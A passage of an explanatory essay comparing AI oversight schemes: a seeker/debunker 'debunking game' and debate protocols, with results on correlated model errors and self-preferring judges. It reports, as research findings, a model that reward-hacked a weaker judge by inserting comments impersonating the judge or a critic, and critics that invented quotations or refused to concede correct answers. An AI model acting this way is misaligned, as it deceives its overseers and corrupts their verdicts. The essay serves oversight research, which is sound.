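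Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Tempting errors are a problem for a debunker too, because the artifacts that survive a seeker's checks are likely to be the tempting ones.

Using models from different companies reduces the overlap by an amount that depends on the test. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their errors. Models from different companies also aren't always independent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same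 wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend has continued, a payer who replaces both agents with better models will get fewer errors overall, but the seeker and debunker will have a larger share of the remaining errors in common. The models in both studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

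*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looks closer to a debunker's work because it compares forecasts of real events. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study's definition of error inflates these figures. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked independent random probabilities between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes. A payer who measures its own agents should compare their error correlation with the correlation unrelated forecasters would have.

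### Favouring one's own output

A model may also judge its own work too kindly, but this bias is hard to distinguish from a correct judgement that the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a reference judgement of the answer's quality, and counts only the excess over the reference as self-preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) also points out that the effects of question difficulty can be mistaken for self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of any answer to it. The fair comparison is between how often it prefers its own wrong answer and how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Suppose a judge approves 40% of its own wrong answers and 35% of the other model's. Its self-preference is 5 points, and the other 35 come from the difficulty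 of the questions.

Using a different model as the debunker would remove the 5 points of self-preference, but a model of similar ability would probably still approve about 35% of the wrong answers. To catch those, the payer needs a better debunker or more evidence.

Bias may also extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several recent studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved similarly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. A debunker weaker than its seeker could dismiss real effects for the same reason.

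### Which remedies fix which failure

Using different models for the two roles mainly reduces shared errors and self-preference. It adds little expense and is probably worthwhile, but the measurements above suggest that the models will still share many errors. Giving the debunker different evidence may help more, as access to the apparatus did at OPERA.

Random pairing makes it harder for a debunker to gain from being lenient, because the seeker cannot choose its debunker and may not meet the same one again. This requires several debunkers that differ from one another. If the payer draws from a hundred copies of one model, any weakness the seeker learns to exploit in one copy will work on all of them. Hiding the seeker's identity from the debunker would also help, though the style of a claim may reveal it.

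Separate pay means the seeker has no influence over the debunker's income. In Gujarat, paying auditors a flat fee from a central fund achieved this. A flat fee also makes planted faults unprofitable, since the debunker earns nothing extra for finding one, but it gives the debunker no reason to work hard. Separate bounties for claims and debunks are also separate pay, and they made planted faults profitable. Where the money comes from matters less than whether the seeker and debunker together earn more when an artifact passes through the system.

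Independent rechecks are the most important remedy, because they supply the outside information that Tirole's owner lacked. They catch artifacts that the debunker let through, whatever the reason. But they do not catch planted faults, because a recheck would only confirm that the debunker was right about the fault. To deter planting, the payer could run a cheap automatic screen for gross faults on every claim before it reaches the debunker, and pay neither agent for any fault the screen finds. Random retests of scientific claims can also serve as rechecks, but they cost far more than a second pollution reading.

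That difference in cost limits how much of the Gujarat result would carry over. A technician could return to the same chimney a few days later and measure nearly the same thing, but rechecking an anomaly may require a new detector. The payer can at least recheck the debunker's own work cheaply by rerunning its code or repairing the fault it named.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their package depended on one another. Higher pay without rechecks would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Rechecks would have had little effect if auditors still needed plants to rehire them. Random assignment would have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of measuring. The experiment did not test these claims separately, but the reasoning applies equally to AI agents. A debunker with too small a computing budget, for example, cannot examine a claim properly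 even if its incentives are perfect.

They also warn that the effect might fade over a longer period if the staff doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. The payer can reduce this risk by periodically changing the recheckers and mixing cases with known answers into their work. If the recheckers are AI agents, at least some should use a model that neither the seeker nor the debunker uses, and people should repeat a small share of the rechecks.

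## Debate between AI systems compared with the debunking game

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge less capable than either. Like the debunking game, it uses one AI system to expose another's mistakes. People could check Gujarat's auditors by repeating their measurements, but debate was designed for harder cases, in which the judge could not work out the right answer alone.

### The 2018 proposal

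*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Nobody assigns sides, so both agents may give the same answer, and neither has to defend something it thinks is false.

The judge follows only one line of argument. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million, and one agent gives a wrong total. It must also give totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to its wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. After about 20 halvings, the dispute is over a single number, and the judge has to do only some addition and check whether that number is prime, instead of counting 78,498 primes.

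The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honest agents win and training favours honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question, but they prove a related result about idealised players. A judge who can only check one agent's answer can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, while a judge who watches a perfectly played debate can settle problems in PSPACE. PSPACE covers anything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and is believed to be much larger than NP.

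### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works because the honest agent can tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes, a researcher who had run debates between people about counterintuitive physics questions, described obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater can't do this. The dishonest debater splits a claim into parts, at least one of which is false, but neither side can find out which.

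*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but can only guess which range contains one. If the debater divides the chosen range into ten each round, an opponent who guesses for three rounds has only one or two chances in a thousand of ending up in a range with a factor.

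Cohen and Glashow were in a similar position in 2011. They knew that OPERA's claim was wrong but not where the error was. If a debate had required them to pick the faulty component, they would have had to guess.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, removes the need to guess. A prover defends an answer and splits it into parts. An estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

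1. The prover states whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or makes no bet. It also splits the claim into parts, with a rule for combining them that both sides accept.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together. A random draw from these probabilities gives each part a value, and the rule turns the values into a result for the whole claim.
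4. The prover chooses one part, and the agents repeat the process on it. In the last round, a human judges the chosen part directly.

In each round the prover gains, and the estimator loses,

w × s × (result − estimate).

The estimate is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion. The result, 1 or 0, comes from the random draw or, in the last round, from the human judge. The bet s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for no bet. The weight w grows from round to round. The prover therefore gains when it correctly predicts which way the estimator will contradict itself or the judge. It also earns a small opening reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches its answer.

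In the obfuscated example, the estimator gives the number almost no chance of being prime and gives each range a modest chance of containing a factor. The prover can't profit because it doesn't know which ranges' chances are too high or too low.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover who can answer every part, and whose argument is stable, earns at least a fixed amount on average, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a bounded factor. That factor includes 2^(3q) as a multiplier, where q is the number of parts in each split. The multiplier is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

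An argument is stable if small errors about the parts cause only small errors about the whole. More precisely, if each part's value is wrong with probability at most ε, the result for the whole must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. The honest prover needs this condition to win, but the estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without it. When an argument is unstable, the protocol may therefore reject a true claim. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem that three of its authors later found and fixed.

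### An anomaly in three laboratories

Suppose a seeker reports that three laboratories with separate equipment have all recorded an anomaly, and both sides agree to count it as real if at least two of the records are sound. For this rule, ρ is 2. With one split, the weights are 1/4 for the opening reward, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the final judgement.

If all three records are sound, an honest estimator gives a probability of 1 throughout. The table shows the seeker's average earnings as prover if the debunker instead starts at a probability of 0.2.

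| Debunker's estimates | Opening reward | Consistency check | Final judgement | Seeker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim, 1 for every record | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for the claim, then 1 for every record | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 for the claim, 0.2 that all the records are sound, otherwise none | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The seeker's gains are the debunker's losses, so the debunker does best by being honest.

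Suppose that two of the three records contain a fault and nobody can tell which two. The debunker gives the claim a probability of 0 and each record a one-in-three chance of being sound. If the seeker picks a record and bets "too low", it gains 2/3 with probability 1/3 and loses 1/3 with probability 2/3, so it gains nothing on average and the debunker wins without finding a fault.

If the seeker secretly knew which record was sound, it could choose that one and earn 2/3, more than an honest seeker earns for a true claim. The theorem rules this out because both agents receive the same input and the estimator can consult the prover's strategy. If the payer lets a seeker keep records to itself, the theorem no longer rules this out.

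The protocol is much weaker when the whole claim depends on one apparatus. OPERA's estimate of its systematic error combined twelve sources, and the claim required all twelve to be right, so ρ is 12. A debunker could say that exactly one of the twelve is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. This answer gives the whole claim a probability of 0, but gives each part an 11/12 probability of being right. Even if all twelve parts were right, checking one would reveal an error of only 1/12, or 0.083, in the debunker's stated probability. If the payer had kept the weights for ρ = 2, the debunker would lose 0.083 by giving this answer and 0.25 by being honest.

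This is the mathematical form of the appeal to an unknown error. With weights for ρ = 12, honesty is rewarded again, but the honest seeker's guaranteed reward falls to 1/144, or about 0.007, while a single bet can win or lose nearly one unit. Only a great many debates would distinguish a reward that small from chance.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of a newer protocol that addresses the same difficulty explicitly. The first agent splits the claim into parts and says which are true. The second agent can either dispute one part or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it shows this, the first agent loses. Suppose the claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and the first agent says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting must not support it, so checking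 one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. Sixteen such checks would all miss it at most about 1% of the time. If the agent instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

The new protocol makes honesty each agent's best policy on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it treats human judgements as a black box. For anomalies, this implies that rules of argument cannot make up for a claim's reliance on a single chain of equipment, so the seeker needs a second, independent chain.

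### Five differences

| | Debate | Debunking game |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge weaker than the debaters | A later event, such as an independent replication |
| Rewards | Zero-sum | Separate, so both agents can gain |
| Roles | The same for both agents in 2018, different in prover-estimator debate | Different, since one claims and the other checks |
| Evidence | Arguments and existing material | Also new tests, repairs and measurements |
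| When the truth arrives | The judge decides when the debate ends | Often years later, or never |

A judge can quickly supply the many rewards that training needs, which is a large practical advantage. In theory, the judge can also get by with reading very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of a given size can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only a few more bits than the logarithm of that size, or about 23 bits for a million components. But using a judge makes the reward depend on what convinces the judge, whereas a debunker scored by a replication gains nothing from being persuasive.

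The zero-sum rule makes planted faults unprofitable for the pair, but it also discourages a critic from conceding. If the judge wrongly upholds one unfounded objection in ten, the critic earns 0.1 on average by objecting to a correct claim and nothing by conceding. Under a proper scoring rule, by contrast, a debunker that believes a claim is probably real earns the most by saying so.

The difference in evidence matters most for anomalies. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about whether a huge picture of the sky supports a theory of the early universe. The debaters can show the judge small regions of the picture, but they cannot point the telescope again. OPERA's physicists resolved their anomaly by testing a cable, and the staff at Parkes resolved theirs by opening a microwave oven.

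### A fault that neither agent can inspect

Debate's assumed advantage depends on the judge being able to check something at the end. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The same problem arises with an instrument fault that neither agent can inspect. The agents can argue about how likely the fault is, but the judge can't check which of them is right.

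The assumption also concerns lies, and a seeker that reports an artifact is usually mistaken, not lying. A debate focuses on the point where the agents disagree. In autumn 2011, a seeker and a debunker who had read OPERA's paper might both have accepted its figure for the fibre delay, because two earlier measurements agreed on it, and they would then have had no reason to discuss it. Even if they had discussed it, a judge would have seen the same two measurements and approved the figure.

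In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that debate assumes at least one agent argues for the correct answer. In their alternative, which drops this assumption, the verifier repeatedly restores a single AI system to a saved state and questions it, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. The verifier then compares a random sample of the answers with an outside source, such as human judgement or a database. This works only if a small share of wrong answers would not change the conclusion. It would not have helped at OPERA, because the outside source would have been the detector's own clock, and every sampled reading would have matched the clock and shared its error.

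A debunker without access to the instrument can still have an advantage if the claimed effect has consequences that can be checked using evidence outside the disputed part. A judge could check Cohen and Glashow's argument against the energies of the neutrinos that OPERA had detected. A debunker could also have compared OPERA's muon times with those of its neighbour LVD.

When the anomaly is real, the debunker can gain an unfair advantage by appealing to an unknown error, because the seeker can't repair a fault that the debunker hasn't named. Irving and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which an agent says a question is too hard to answer. They propose that the judge reward this only if the agent successfully argues that ignorance is justified. A debunker who appeals to an unknown error could be held to the same standard, for instance by having to explain why the available checks would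 have missed it.

### Experiments on debate

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used pixels in place of arguments. They trained a judge program to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two agents saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the agents chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so the judge always received true evidence.

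Later experiments used language, often testing debate on *QuALITY*, a set of questions about long texts. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Longer debates did better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that 2024 experiments with language models found similar gains when the judge lacked the text, but weaker or no gains when the judge had it. Debate may therefore have helped partly by bringing hidden evidence to the judge. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised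 system grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the evidence. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles. Debate improved the judge's macro F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings. The changes in the other two, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were consistent with chance.

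Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In the pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

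People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements about little-known technologies. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

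| Judge and method | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement for people, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The other changes could be due to chance. But the evidence that debate beats consultancy for people is weaker than it appears in the table, because the debate group started 10 points lower. The groups finished about 9 points apart, and if they had 92 and 80 members, as the percentages imply, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. Most of the AI judges started with the right answer, which left them less room to improve. The human judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a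 debate.

Debate may not be the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI experts work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure did better than debate with the weakest judge, by 6.3% on average, but worse with two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from one pair of experts, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

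The experiments above use debate to help a judge with one decision, but the 2018 proposal was to train AI systems with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge scored solutions without seeing the correct answers, which the team used only to measure the results.

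Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to play both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of "correct" votes, and the critic's was the share of "incorrect" votes. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

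The critic behaved as expected in a zero-sum game. Early in training it often conceded that solutions were correct, but later it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It sometimes quibbled over the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

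### An advocate, or a debunker alone

Debate experiments give some support to the idea of giving the anomaly an advocate. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. A payer without expertise in the disputed field is in a similar position to the weakened judge. Someone has to point out when an objection is wrong, and nobody did so when a critic in the Agon system misread an earlier paper.

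The seeker shouldn't be the advocate, because it gains whenever its claims pass. The advocate also shouldn't have to defend every claim. If 95 in 100 claimed anomalies are artifacts, an advocate that must always defend them spends nearly all its effort making false claims sound convincing. Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their own positions partly to avoid training agents to deceive. Letting the advocate concede would keep that safeguard, if conceding doesn't cost it money.

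One of the training experiments supports using a lone debunker scored by later evidence. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic in two further ways, both using the true answers. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Persuading a judge was harder than recognising the truth, and a debunker scored on how the claim is eventually resolved doesn't have to persuade anyone. But this comparison overstates the debunker's advantage, because the mathematics problems came with answers and most anomalies don't. If a claim is never resolved, the payer has to rely on someone's judgement, which a debate may improve.

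A lone debunker is also cheaper, and the finding that one critique gives most of the benefit suggests that a payer doesn't need a full debate over every claim. The payer could call in an advocate only when the debunker recommends dismissing a claim that would be valuable if real.

The payer can then score the advocate by later evidence too, the way Replication Markets rewarded traders for improving on the previous price. Suppose the debunker in 2011 gave a probability of 0.83 that the Lorimer burst was a peryton, after considering only the dispersion measure. The advocate points out that the burst appeared in only a few beams and arrived before sunrise, and gives its own probability of 0.17. When the burst turns out to be real, the debunker's squared error is 0.69 and the advocate's is 0.03, so the advocate earns the difference, 0.66. If the burst had been a peryton, the advocate would have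 lost 0.66. An advocate with nothing to add can repeat the debunker's figure and neither earn nor lose anything.
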